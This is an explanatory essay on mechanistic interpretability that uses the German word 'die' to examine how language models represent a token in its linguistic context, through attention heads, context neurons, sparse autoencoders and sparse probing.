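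An attention head could also form the conjunction, as an MLP neuron can. It sets its weights by comparing the current token with earlier ones, so it could draw on German words only when the current token is " die". Its weights still have to sum to one at every other token, so it would need to put them where they have little effect. The first token of the text is a plausible place, since Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) note in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that large language models tend to attend heavily to it. This is only a possibility, but a model with such a head could behave as if it had a "die in German" neuron without having one.

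### How attention heads summarise a text

The toy example did not cover how a model computes the neuron's context part. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, worked out how the first layer of GPT-2 Small computes one.

The first layer has 12 attention heads. Gibson split each head's weights into a part that depends on position and a part that depends on the tokens. In simplified notation, the weight on the token at position $i$ is

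$$a_i = \frac{p_i \, c_i}{\sum_j p_j \, c_j}$$

Here $p_i$ is the weight the head would give to position $i$ if every token were the same, and $c_i$ is a factor for how much the head favours the particular token there. The split is approximate because GPT-2 adds its position vectors to the embeddings and then rescales the sum, which mixes the two. For the six heads that Gibson went on to use, the approximation typically moved only about 5% of the attention weight to different positions.

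Some heads put most of their attention on the last few tokens, others spread it evenly over the whole text, and a third group spreads it widely but gives gradually less to more distant tokens. The six heads belong to the third group.

The sum in the denominator makes it hard to understand what these heads contribute, because the weight on each token depends on all the other tokens. One can't say what "London" contributes without knowing the rest of the text. If the denominator were constant, every token would make a fixed contribution.

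Heads with spread-out weights come close to this because an average over many tokens varies less than an average over a few. Suppose the factor $c$ averages 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.5 across tokens. If a head spreads its weights evenly over 100 independently drawn tokens, the denominator has a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.25 for four tokens. If the head's weights depend little on which tokens are present, $c$ itself varies less, which further reduces the variation in the denominator.

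Words in real text are not independent, so Gibson checked whether the result held there. With "the" as the current token, the denominators stayed moderately stable throughout each text. Across 1,000 texts, they also clustered around a common value. The three least steady heads attend more to stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") to varying degrees, so their denominators shift with how many of these a passage contains. Program code produced outliers in two of these heads.

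This stability allowed a shortcut. Gibson ran the model on a single "calibration text" with an average density of stop words, recorded the six denominators, and used them as constants for every other text. The combined effect of the six heads on a given neuron then becomes a weighted sum:

$$\text{context} \approx \sum_i p_i \, k(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $k(x_i)$ is a fixed number, positive or negative, for how strongly that token pushes this neuron's input. (A single set of position weights stands in for the six heads, since theirs are similar.) One can compute $k$ for all 50,257 vocabulary entries from the model's weights and the six constants, without collecting the neuron's activations over a large corpus.

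This weighted sum is the context part of the toy neuron, and it can be slow to reflect a change of language. If the head averages evenly over the last 100 tokens, German tokens count as 1 and English ones as 0. When a page of English switches to German, the context part is only 0.1 after ten German tokens. The toy neuron would need more than 50 German tokens before it fired at " die". Heads whose weights decline with distance would adapt somewhat faster, and heads that concentrate on recent tokens would adapt faster still.

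### The neurons found from the weights

Gibson used the numbers $k$ to search all 3,072 neurons in the layer, keeping each neuron whose 20th largest absolute value of $k$ passed a threshold. Using the 20th value presumably helps exclude neurons with only a few extreme tokens. Gibson chose the threshold to keep at least 100 neurons, and the count given in the paper's abstract is "hundreds". These counts depend on the threshold, so they don't estimate how many first-layer neurons use context.

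Neuron 704 separates Commonwealth from American English. The tokens that push its input up most include "favour", "colour", "BBC" and "NHS", and those that push it down most include "favor", "color", "GOP" and "baseball". The fragment "recogn" also pushes the input up, while "recognize" and "recognized", which are whole tokens, push it down. The American spellings were probably frequent enough in the tokenizer's data to get their own tokens, which leaves "recogn" to appear mostly in "recognise".

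Other neurons respond to astronomy, religious writing and program code. Neuron 704 didn't activate on the calibration text, so its pattern can't have come from that text. This partly protects the method from the interpretability illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues described, in which a neuron's apparent meaning changes depending on which collection of texts is used to study it. But someone still has to read the list of tokens and choose a label.

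To test the shortcut, Gibson replaced the current token at each position of a text with "the" and measured the six heads' actual contribution to the neuron's input. Over 1,000 random web texts, the median correlation between the actual and approximate contributions was 0.95, and the approximation left a median of 14% of the variance unexplained. It did worse on texts with unusual word frequencies. On a passage from the Bible, for example, it consistently underestimated the contribution to the neuron for religious writing. Gibson suggests calibrating on program code when studying code. For the same reason, a German calibration text would make sense when studying German.

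There is good evidence that a first layer can build a linear summary of the surrounding text and that individual neurons respond to it. The current token was always "the", so it remains untested whether a neuron can respond only when that context is combined with a particular token. Neuron 704 might be a context neuron that responds to British text at any token, or it might respond only at some tokens. Replacing "the" with a range of other tokens would distinguish these possibilities.

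This kind of summary is also limited because the words it counts can themselves be ambiguous. It is a weighted count, so " war" contributes the same amount to a neuron's input whether it is a German verb or an English noun. In "In Berlin war die", each of the earlier words could be German or English, so its contribution is a compromise between the two readings, and the first layer can make little use of the words' order. Later layers can do better because the vectors they use already contain the results of earlier attention. They can also use the output of context neurons, such as a neuron active throughout German text in Pythia, a family of public research models.

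Many models newer than GPT-2 use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position. A head could then favour one token over another at some distances and do the opposite at others, so the clean split into $p$ and $c$ may fail. Gibson looked at this briefly in Pythia and could not rule it out.

### Language in the attention heads of newer models

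Information about the language also appears very early in newer models. In *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the language from a model's internal vectors. They used six multilingual models and five languages (English, Spanish, Chinese, French and German). The probes' average accuracy rose by 73.5 to 80.7 percentage points, depending on the model, between the embeddings and the output of the first layer.

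Such large jumps imply that the probes started near chance, which is 20% with five languages. This is odd because the embedding of an ordinary word like "Frau" should be enough to identify its language. The probes may have read positions where the token is uninformative, such as a full stop, though this is a guess about the set-up. If so, the jump must come almost entirely from attention. A probe can also find information in a vector that the rest of the model never uses.

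Altering the vectors or switching off heads can show whether the information matters. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) did both in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Copying the residual stream at the prompt's last token from one run into a run in another language moved the first word of the answer most of the way to the first run's language. This worked from about layer 4 onwards.

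The researchers also identified 16 attention heads that together strongly affect the language of the answer. In a model with 8 billion parameters, setting these heads' outputs to zero switched the answer to English in 94% of German and French runs but in none of the Chinese runs. The Chinese runs did switch when the researchers instead set the heads to their average output for English, German or French, so the result depends a good deal on what replaces the heads' output. No single head had a large effect.

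All 16 heads are in layer 4 or later, and by then the last prompt token already carries information about the language. The heads therefore use information gathered earlier in the model, and finding them doesn't show where the model first identifies the language. The experiment also measures the language the model writes in, and a model can read German while writing English. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) also tests the output language, by replacing the vector at the last prompt token in one layer at a time and checking which language the model then writes in. For an ambiguous " die" in the middle of a text, the relevant language is that of the preceding words.

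*Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) masked attention heads one at a time and measured the effect on English and Hindi. Some heads mattered only for English, some only for Hindi, some for both and some for neither. Because the study tested only two languages, with 500 aligned examples, a "Hindi-specific" head could also serve Urdu or Nepali. The paper makes a similar point about the heads that had no effect, which might matter for a language it didn't test, such as Japanese. *Focusing on Language* also found both language-specific and general heads, in Aya-23-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. Its method scores the heads with one forward and one backward pass through the model, which takes much less compute than masking them one by one.

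These results make it likely that attention heads specialise by language to some degree, but they do not show that a head labelled "German" supplies the context part for a neuron at " die". Testing that would require switching the head off and checking whether the neuron stops activating.

### Information below zero

The toy neuron used ReLU, so its output was exactly zero below the threshold. Most language models use smoother functions such as GeLU, which can output small negative values. With the approximation of GeLU from the SoLU work, the toy neuron gives 0.35 for " die" in German, about −0.15 for both " die" in English and " Haus" in German, and −0.11 for " house" in English. Its output is still positive only for " die" in German, but it is no longer exactly zero in the other three cases.

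Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) found in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* that these negative values can matter a lot. A pre-activation is a neuron's value after the weighted sum and before the non-linear function. They studied the neurons whose pre-activations over a body of text were distributed least like a bell curve. These "Wasserstein neurons", named after the measure of distance between distributions, tend to give very different values to similar inputs.

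In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, the group took the top 1% of such neurons in each layer and set only their negative pre-activations to zero, which made the models much worse at predicting text. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so higher is worse) doubled when this was done to 2% of neurons in Llama and Mistral, and to 5% in Qwen. The same change to randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect.

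The damage was concentrated in grammar. The group had to alter about 50% of the most ordinary neurons in Mistral, 35% in Llama and 20% in Qwen to reduce predictive ability as much as altering 1% of Wasserstein neurons did. They then gave both versions of each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. Only the models with altered Wasserstein neurons did much worse than before, although both versions were about equally bad at predicting text. In Llama, the extra prediction errors fell on determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, and changes to the early layers harmed grammar most.

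Kong and colleagues formed 1,000 random pairs of tokens from running text and picked the ten pairs that one neuron in Pythia 1.4B separated most, relative to how similar their input vectors were. One pair was "for" and "the". In eight of the ten pairs, the neuron's values before GeLU were both negative, but one was much more negative than the other. GeLU preserves part of this difference because it maps strongly negative inputs to almost zero and mildly negative ones to clearly negative outputs. For instance, it maps −3 to about −0.02 and −0.7 to −0.16.

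A neuron could separate German " die" from English " die" in the same way, with a value of −0.7 for one and −3 for the other. Someone who looked only at the texts where the neuron fires most strongly would see neither, and would label it by whatever unrelated pattern drives it above zero. Kong and colleagues worked with English text, and no one has shown that neurons do this for languages. But the neurons they studied do separate articles like "the", among other words, and German "die" is an article.

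The problem is probably smaller for the original "die" neurons. SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax value across the layer, which is tiny for a negative input when another neuron is strongly active. With inputs of 4, −1, 0 and 0, the −1 becomes about −0.006. The LayerNorm that follows can enlarge small values, but only if the whole output vector is small.

For ordinary models, a search for token-in-context neurons should record the pre-activation at every occurrence of the token, including those where the neuron appears inactive. Ablation tests should also account for these occurrences, because setting the GeLU version of the toy neuron to zero in English text changes its output at " die" from −0.15 to 0. This could shift predictions for English even though the neuron never "fires" there.

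## Is "die in German" held by one neuron or spread over many?

The toy neuron responded only to one combination of token and language, but a real network could spread this detection over several neurons. Each might respond to "die" in German and also to a few unrelated things. Later layers could still recognise German "die", because nothing else would activate all of these neurons together. Anyone who inspected the neurons one at a time would miss that they jointly detect it.

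### Early neurons that respond to many phrases

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found neurons of this sort in the early layers of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They looked for neurons that respond to 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose parts mean something different on their own. This resembles detecting German "die", because a neuron that detects "social security" has to respond to " security" only after " social", just as one that detects German "die" has to respond to " die" only after German text.

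For each phrase, the researchers looked for neurons that fired on the whole phrase but not on word pairs that contained only one of its words. They found many that made this distinction almost perfectly. But when they tested these neurons on a much wider range of text, each one also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the second layer of the smallest model fired on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). Someone who saw only those 20 examples could easily have concluded that the neuron detects a piece of a German word.

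Together, neurons like this can still identify a phrase. In one example, three neurons from the same layer each fired on "social security" and on many other things, some of them more strongly. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the group observed.

The same scheme would work for "die". Here is a version with invented activations:

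| Token in context | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " die" in German | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| " security" after " social" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "<" in Python | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| " factors" after " prime" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A later neuron with a threshold of 2.5 would respond only to German "die". Suppose every feature uses three neurons and no two features share more than one. Each feature then uses three pairs of neurons, and a layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs, so there is room for about 43,500 features. The scheme can fail when several features are active at once, because three other features could each activate one of the three neurons and also produce a sum of 3. This rarely matters for phrases, since only one pair of tokens can end at a given position, or for "die in German" and "die in Dutch", since a single "die" can't be both.

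The separation shows that a later layer could read the phrase from these neurons, but not that any layer does. Gurnee and colleagues have some indirect evidence from all the neurons. In their idealised version of a code spread over many neurons, each neuron has large input weights and a strongly negative bias, which keeps partial matches below the threshold. They measured both in every layer of every model and found the combination most marked in roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers. The "die" neurons in the SoLU models were also in early layers, but SoLU pushes features onto single neurons and Pythia's activation function does not. I would therefore expect the early detectors for "die" in an ordinary model to be spread over many neurons.

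Pythia also differs from most models by running each layer's attention and MLP in parallel rather than one after the other, so neurons in the first layer receive information only about the current token. Neurons that respond to a token in a specific context therefore can't appear before the second layer.

### Why training can favour a mixed neuron

Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, so features could not overlap. Individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

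They explain this with a model that has a single neuron, either on or off, and four equally common features. For "die", the features could be its uses in German, Dutch, Afrikaans and English, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron is on only for German, the model predicts perfectly there but has to guess among three tokens otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both German and Dutch, the model always has to guess between two tokens and its average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours this mixed neuron.

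Two neurons can distinguish four languages if both can be on at once. If the first is on for German and Dutch, and the second for German and Afrikaans, then both are on for German, only the first for Dutch, only the second for Afrikaans, and neither for English. If one neuron were instead dedicated to German and the other to Dutch, both would be off for Afrikaans and English, so the pair couldn't tell those two languages apart.

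Because of this, the Anthropic group gave up on designing language models with clean neurons, the aim of SoLU, and turned to a method for separating the features after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method uses a second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It takes the activations of a layer as a vector $x$ and rewrites them as a sum of features:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i \, d_i$$

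Each $d_i$ is a direction with one weight per neuron and a length of 1, and $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at this token. The vector $b$ is the same for every token. The set of all directions is called the dictionary. In the invented example above, the ideal direction for German "die" would have equal weights on neurons A, B and C, and zero on all others.

The SAE computes each strength much as an MLP neuron computes its activation:

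$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i)$$

Training adjusts $b$, the directions $d_i$, the reading weights $e_i$ and the thresholds $c_i$ to make the following quantity small, on average over many tokens:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the rewritten vector. The first term penalises errors in the rewriting, the second penalises the total strength of the features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A dictionary with more directions than neurons allows infinitely many ways to write the same vector, and the second term favours those that use few features. The language model doesn't change.

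In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied this to a tiny transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on its activations at 8 billion tokens, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. When they replaced the activations with reconstructions from a 4,096-feature dictionary, the model kept 79% of the MLP layer's reduction in loss. It kept 94.5% with the largest dictionary.

One author also rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activations, which avoids the main weakness of the SoLU rating study. On a scale where scores above 8 meant "quite interpretable", the median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. But he was the only rater, and he rated only 162 features and neurons in total.

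### Features for "<" and "the"

The smallest dictionary had features for "<" in HTML and "the" in mathematical text, as well as features for German text and French text. Larger dictionaries had far more token-in-context features, and one had over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context.

The "the" features predicted different words. The general mathematical one raised the scores of words like "denominator" and "remainder". In a larger dictionary, a "the" feature for machine learning raised the scores of "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra raised "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation raised "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

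The label "token in context" doesn't fit all of these features exactly. The mathematical "the" feature also fired on "special" and "this" before mathematical nouns, so a more accurate label may be "a mathematical noun phrase comes next". A feature for German "die" could similarly respond to "diese" ("this" or "these").

### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues made their most detailed case with a feature for Arabic script, from the dictionary of 4,096 features. They scored each token by how much more likely it was in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share ranged from 25% for the weakest activations to 98% for the strong ones.

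The feature was less sensitive. It did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic counterpart of "the", where a second Arabic feature fired instead. When the tokenizer split an Arabic character into two tokens, the feature usually fired only on the last one. Over 40 million tokens, its activations correlated with the script score at 0.74, a figure that reflects both missed Arabic tokens and firing on other tokens.

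As expected, the feature also raised the scores of Arabic characters, and setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The SAE was trained only on activations, with no information about their effect on the next token, so these effects are good evidence that the model uses the feature.

No single neuron closely matched the Arabic script feature. The feature's direction had weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest were negative. The neuron whose activations correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. That neuron was also the best match for a Hebrew feature, with a correlation of only 0.1. The researchers searched the 20 strongest activations of every neuron and found Arabic script in just one example.

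The authors think languages are natural candidates for sharing neurons because they rarely occur together. A neuron that responds to both Arabic and Korean causes trouble mainly when the model has to represent both at the same token. Otherwise, the model can tell which of the two is present from other neurons that respond to different mixtures of languages.

The Arabic case shows that a feature can be specific, useful to the model and almost undetectable in single neurons. But it is an easier case than "die". Most Arabic tokens are recognisable on their own, and the feature also covers Persian and Urdu, so it doesn't have to use the surrounding text to tell apart languages that share a word.

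Neel Nanda's replication on another one-layer model suggests that most features are spread out in this way. A single neuron accounted well for the direction of 4% of his features, and two to ten neurons for another 4%. The remaining 92% drew on many neurons.

### Feature splitting

The number of features for a given context depends on the size of the SAE's dictionary. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. The SoLU work on neuron splitting compared different models, whereas feature splitting compares different SAEs trained on the same model.

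The dictionary with 512 features had one feature for base64 strings, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The split between letters and digits follows from how the tokenizer works. It merges neighbouring digits such as "8" and "9" into the single token "89", so a digit that stands alone as a token is almost never followed by another digit. The digit feature therefore predicts much the same tokens as the letter feature, but with much lower scores for digits.

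Splitting also explains why some features in the small dictionaries fire on every instance of one token. One fired on " P" at the start of words like " Pattern". An MLP feature like this is odd because a model doesn't need one to learn what usually follows " P". Larger dictionaries instead had many " P" features, each for a different context.

A small dictionary might therefore contain a feature for "die" or a feature for German, while "die in German" appears only in a larger one. The authors conjecture that the model has an ideal set of features grouped in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary merges each cluster into a single summary feature. But the growing number of "the" features may also mean that a larger SAE will keep producing finer combinations whether or not the model uses them.

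### Do these features come from the model or the method?

To test part of this suspicion, Bricken and colleagues randomly rearranged the numbers inside each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the scrambled model. Many of the SAE's features fired on single tokens, such as "file" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as code, and the researchers could make little sense of them. A model therefore doesn't need to learn anything for an SAE to find single-token features, but sensible features for a token in context apparently depend on learning. The researchers judged by inspection how sensible the features were and didn't measure it.

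They also trained a second transformer from a different random start and found a matching Arabic-script feature, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original feature. The median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for the median neuron. This is reassuring, but an SAE with a consistent bias would also produce similar features from two models trained on the same text.

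Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) later found clear signs of such a bias in a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small. In *Tokenized SAEs*, they estimate that 35 to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. In layer 8, the first 21 features included ones for "told", "example" and "With".

Their explanation is that an SAE is trained on ordinary text, where some short sequences are more than a million times as common as others. The SAE can reduce its average error most by accurately reproducing the vectors for the common sequences. The effect is probably stronger here than in Bricken's model, because these SAEs read the residual stream, which still contains the token's embedding.

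Pairs are a particular problem for "die" because in German it often follows a preposition, as in "für die" and "auf die". A feature that merely reconstructs a few such pairs would fire on German "die" and almost nothing else, so it could be mistaken for a "die in German" feature even if it used no representation of German. One could rule this out by checking whether the feature still fires on "die" after rarer words.

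### Two parts or one combination?

Even a feature that passes this test might be an artefact, because the SAE could have merged "die" and "German" when the model represents them separately. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes the alternatives using the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe's example of coloured shapes, and the same choices exist for words and languages. A model that has to represent four words in each of four languages could use 16 neurons, one for each combination. It could use eight, four for the words and four for the languages, which Olah calls composition. Or it could give each of the 16 combinations its own pattern across only four neurons, an extreme form of superposition.

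These arrangements are hard to tell apart from the outside. Even if the model had 16 dedicated neurons and no separate feature for German, a simple classifier could identify German perfectly by adding up the activations of the four German neurons. A successful classifier therefore doesn't show that the model has a separate feature for German.

The sparsity penalty makes the SAE favour combinations. Suppose the vector at German "die" is exactly the sum of a "die" direction and a "German" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. The SAE can reproduce it perfectly in two ways:

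| Features used | Strengths | Total penalised |
|---|---|---|
| "die" and "German" | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| "die in German" | √2 | about 1.41 |

A single "die in German" feature adds less to the SAE's sparsity penalty than separate features for "die" and German, so training will tend to create one even if the model has only the two parts. Each combined feature takes up a place in the SAE's dictionary, so only frequent combinations are worth including. A larger dictionary has room for more of them, so this bias would also produce feature splitting, where one general feature is replaced by several more specific ones.

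The same arithmetic can leave gaps in the general feature. Once "die in German" includes the German direction, the SAE uses less total activation strength if its "German" feature stays inactive on "die". This problem is called feature absorption, and Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom cite work on it by Chanin and others. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent "die" as German, because that information is now in the specific feature. The Arabic feature's inactivity on "al-" fits this pattern, although the model may also treat the prefix differently.

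Tokenised SAEs, which Dooms and Wilhelm propose as a remedy, remove much of this incentive. They add a table with one vector for each token:

$$\hat{x} = b + \text{table}(t) + \sum_i f_i \, d_i$$

where $t$ is the current token. Each vector in the table starts as the model's activations for that token with no text before it. The table's contribution is free, so the features need to describe only what the context has changed. In the example above, the table would supply the "die" direction and a general "German" feature would supply the rest at a cost of 1. A dedicated feature would save nothing.

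In GPT-2 Small, tokenised SAEs matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features, and fewer than 5% of their features responded to any token on its own. The authors also rated the complexity of 20 features from each SAE on a five-point scale, without knowing the SAE's type. For one pair of SAEs, the average was 1.7 without the table and 3.0 with it, though they caution that the sample is small. If a "die in German" feature still appeared in a tokenised SAE, it would be much better evidence that the model itself forms the combination.

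Models probably do form some combinations. Bricken and colleagues point out that if their model represented "the" and "physics" separately, it could only add its predictions for words that usually follow "the" to its predictions for words that are common in physics. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics text allows more specific predictions, so they expect that many such features are at least partly real. The same argument applies to predicting " Frau" after German " die".

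Dutch and Afrikaans provide a stricter example. "The book" is "het boek" in Dutch and "die boek" in Afrikaans. In Dutch, "boek" doesn't take "die", and in Afrikaans "het" means "has" and rarely comes directly before "boek". If the score of " boek" is only the sum of a token effect and a language effect, the two correct combinations have the same total as the two incorrect ones, so the correct ones can't both score higher than the incorrect ones.

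In Bricken's one-layer model, the MLP is the last place where the model can combine token and language. A deeper model can represent "die" and "Afrikaans" separately through many layers and combine them later, so a dedicated early feature is less necessary.

One could look for the combination directly in the activations, without an SAE. Take " in", which is common in both German and English, and average the activation vectors at each token over many sentences in each language. Then calculate

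$$(x_{\text{die, German}} - x_{\text{die, English}}) - (x_{\text{in, German}} - x_{\text{in, English}})$$

If the model only adds a token part and a language part, the remainder is zero. A large remainder would mean that German changes the vector for "die" differently from the vector for "in". The remainder will hardly ever be exactly zero after a non-linear function, so its size and its effect on the predictions matter more than whether it is zero.

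### Features that act together

SAEs sometimes find separate parts despite their bias. Clarke and colleagues looked for features that fired together on the same token more often than chance would predict, in GPT-2 Small and in Gemma-2-2b, a Google model from 2024. In the first layer of GPT-2, they found a feature for each day of the week and an eighth that fired along with these when the token had no space in front. The SAE therefore represented "Friday" without a space as two parts. On its own, the eighth feature looked like another one for Tuesday, and the researchers could see its role only when they examined the whole group.

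Other groups of features separated the meanings of an ambiguous token. Five features in layer 8 of GPT-2 covered different uses of "how". One was strongest in questions like "How did you guys meet?" and another in statements about degree, like "how difficult this issue is". In phrases that could be either a question or a statement, such as "how I train you", the activation was split between the two features. In Gemma, a similar group for the possessive apostrophe separated named people, people in general and inanimate things, again with a gradual transition.

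The researchers suggest that shared activation may represent the model's uncertainty between readings. If so, the " die" in "In Berlin war die" might weakly activate both a German and an English feature, whereas the toy neuron did not activate there. But the groups became smaller and rarer as the dictionaries grew, and the researchers conclude that they occur mainly in small SAEs. They also cite work by Bussmann and others that broke SAE features into "meta-latents", so a feature in a dictionary isn't necessarily a basic unit.

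Some information may not appear as a meaningful feature. *Relational Composition* (2024) warns that a model could link two features through a kind of identity tag that doesn't represent anything about the input. A search for meaningful directions would then find "die" and "German" but miss the tag that links them.

### The renewed case for neurons

Because of these problems with SAEs, some researchers have returned to studying neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The parts of these models that perform simple tasks often contain neurons for natural concepts, but the constraint makes the models somewhat less capable. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, presents evidence that the method for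 isolating those parts can give a misleading account of how the model works. As with SoLU, clean neurons in a specially designed model are also weak evidence about neurons in ordinary models.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model from 2024, needs to match a verb to its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should score "are" higher than "is". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to this difference in scores, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average activation. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost the entire difference. Setting only those neurons to their averages removed almost all of it. The same number of features from a public set of SAEs did no better.

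Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream, whose coordinates have no special meaning. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' own activations, which reduced the number of units needed by a factor of about 100. A better method for estimating contributions closed the remaining gap.

This result is consistent with neurons responding to many phrases, because it shows only that few neurons matter for one task. Each of them may do something unrelated in other text. If a model represented "die in German" with three mixed neurons, as in the invented example, the method would report a small, accurate circuit of three neurons, even though none of them was specific to "die". Grammatical number in English is also much more common than "die in German", so the model may have represented it more cleanly.

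Newer models may nevertheless be better at putting a token and its context into a single neuron. Llama's MLP neurons are gated, which means that each multiplies two weighted sums of the residual stream:

$$\text{activation} = \text{act}(w_1 \cdot r) \times (w_2 \cdot r)$$

If the first sum is positive only in German text and the second only at " die", their product is positive only at German " die". The older toy neuron needed a carefully placed threshold to do the same. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may have helped models fit in more features while keeping few neurons active, but they did not test this.

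Their other main experiment comes closest to the "die" neurons. They traced how a version of the same model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 neurons that contributed heavily, they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These included a pair for the word "capital", one labelled "English-specific" and the other "multilingual", and a similar pair for "state". Spanish and Portuguese also use the spelling "capital" for the city, so the English-specific neuron could be a modern counterpart of the "die" neurons.

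The labels are weak evidence because they draw on descriptions written by a language model, and the experiment used only English questions. Changing the activations of the whole "capital" group altered the model's answer, but that group had six neurons, so the effect can't be attributed to the "English-specific" one. Changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer. Measuring the "English-specific" neuron's activation on matched English and Spanish sentences containing " capital" would show whether it responds to the word in only one language.

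## What do neurons for a whole language or format do?

A context neuron for German is active at nearly every token of a German text, including " die", " Haus" and the commas, while the "die in German" neuron in *Softmax Linear Units* is active only at " die". If the context neuron is in an earlier layer, it adds its output to the residual stream at every German token, so a later neuron that reads the stream at " die" can use that signal to detect the German word. In an appendix to their 2023 study, Gurnee and colleagues similarly describe "Die in Dutch" as the sum of a general "is in Dutch" feature and a feature for the token.

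The toy neuron from earlier took its evidence straight from attention, as a weighted count of German-looking words. Such a count is uneven. It might be 0.7 in one German passage, 0.9 in another and 0.3 in a Dutch one. A pair of context neurons can even it out:

$$\text{signal} = 5\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.4) - 5\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.6)$$

Here $x$ is the count. The signal is 0 for any count up to 0.4 and 1 for any count of 0.6 or more. The toy neuron's activation at " die" would be 0.2 in the first German passage and 0.4 in the second with the raw count, but 0.5 in both with the signal, and the Dutch passage would then contribute nothing. Gurnee and colleagues call this saturation and suggest it as one function of MLP neurons when many small clues bear on a yes-or-no question.

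This explanation is limited because a context neuron can only help with combinations that the model forms in later layers. Gurnee and colleagues found context neurons mainly in the middle layers, but the "die" neurons were in early layers. The "die" neurons therefore probably relied on the count from attention, or on early context neurons like those that Gibson found in the first layer of GPT-2.

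### Sparse probing

An ordinary probe can identify French by adding up weak signals from all the neurons in a layer. Gurnee and colleagues limited each probe to $k$ neurons, a method they call sparse probing. With $k = 1$, the probe applies a threshold to one neuron's activation, so it succeeds only if that neuron alone separates French from the other languages.

For human languages, they used 28,084 passages of about 512 tokens each from the proceedings of the European Parliament, in nine languages. They averaged each neuron's activation over each passage and looked for neurons whose averages differed most between, say, French and the rest. Then they fitted the threshold and scored the probe on new passages. The score was F1, which combines specificity and sensitivity:

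$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{specificity} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

This is a fairly strict test because the set had nine languages, including Spanish, Italian and Portuguese in about the same amounts as French. A neuron that responded to all four Romance languages would have perfect sensitivity to French but only 25% specificity, giving an F1 of 0.4.

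Ranking neurons by the difference in their averages is crude, but it worked well. Across all the features in the study, which also included grammar and facts about people, the best single neuron found this way averaged an F1 of 0.83, against 0.57 for a random neuron. A method designed to find the provably best neurons took about 180 times as long and did no better for single neurons.

Averaging over a passage can't separate a neuron that fires on all French text from one that fires only on French nouns, because both have a higher average in French. The researchers therefore recorded the activations of the neurons they had found at every token. They acknowledge that the probe could also have picked up a style or topic along with the language, because all the passages are parliamentary speech. Even with token-level recordings, a neuron that responded to French only in formal debate would look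 the same as one that responded to all French.

### The French and Go neurons

Gurnee and colleagues published examples of context neurons for human languages, programming languages and sources of text such as US patents. In Pythia-70M, the smallest model in the study, one neuron is active almost only on French tokens. In the 1-billion-parameter model, another is active almost only on code in the programming language Go.

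The Go neuron is active on "return" and on other tokens of Go code, so it is better described as a context neuron than as a token-in-context neuron. The two types are easy to confuse. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but this neuron fires on it only when the code is in Go, so someone who tested that keyword alone would conclude that the neuron detects "return in Go".

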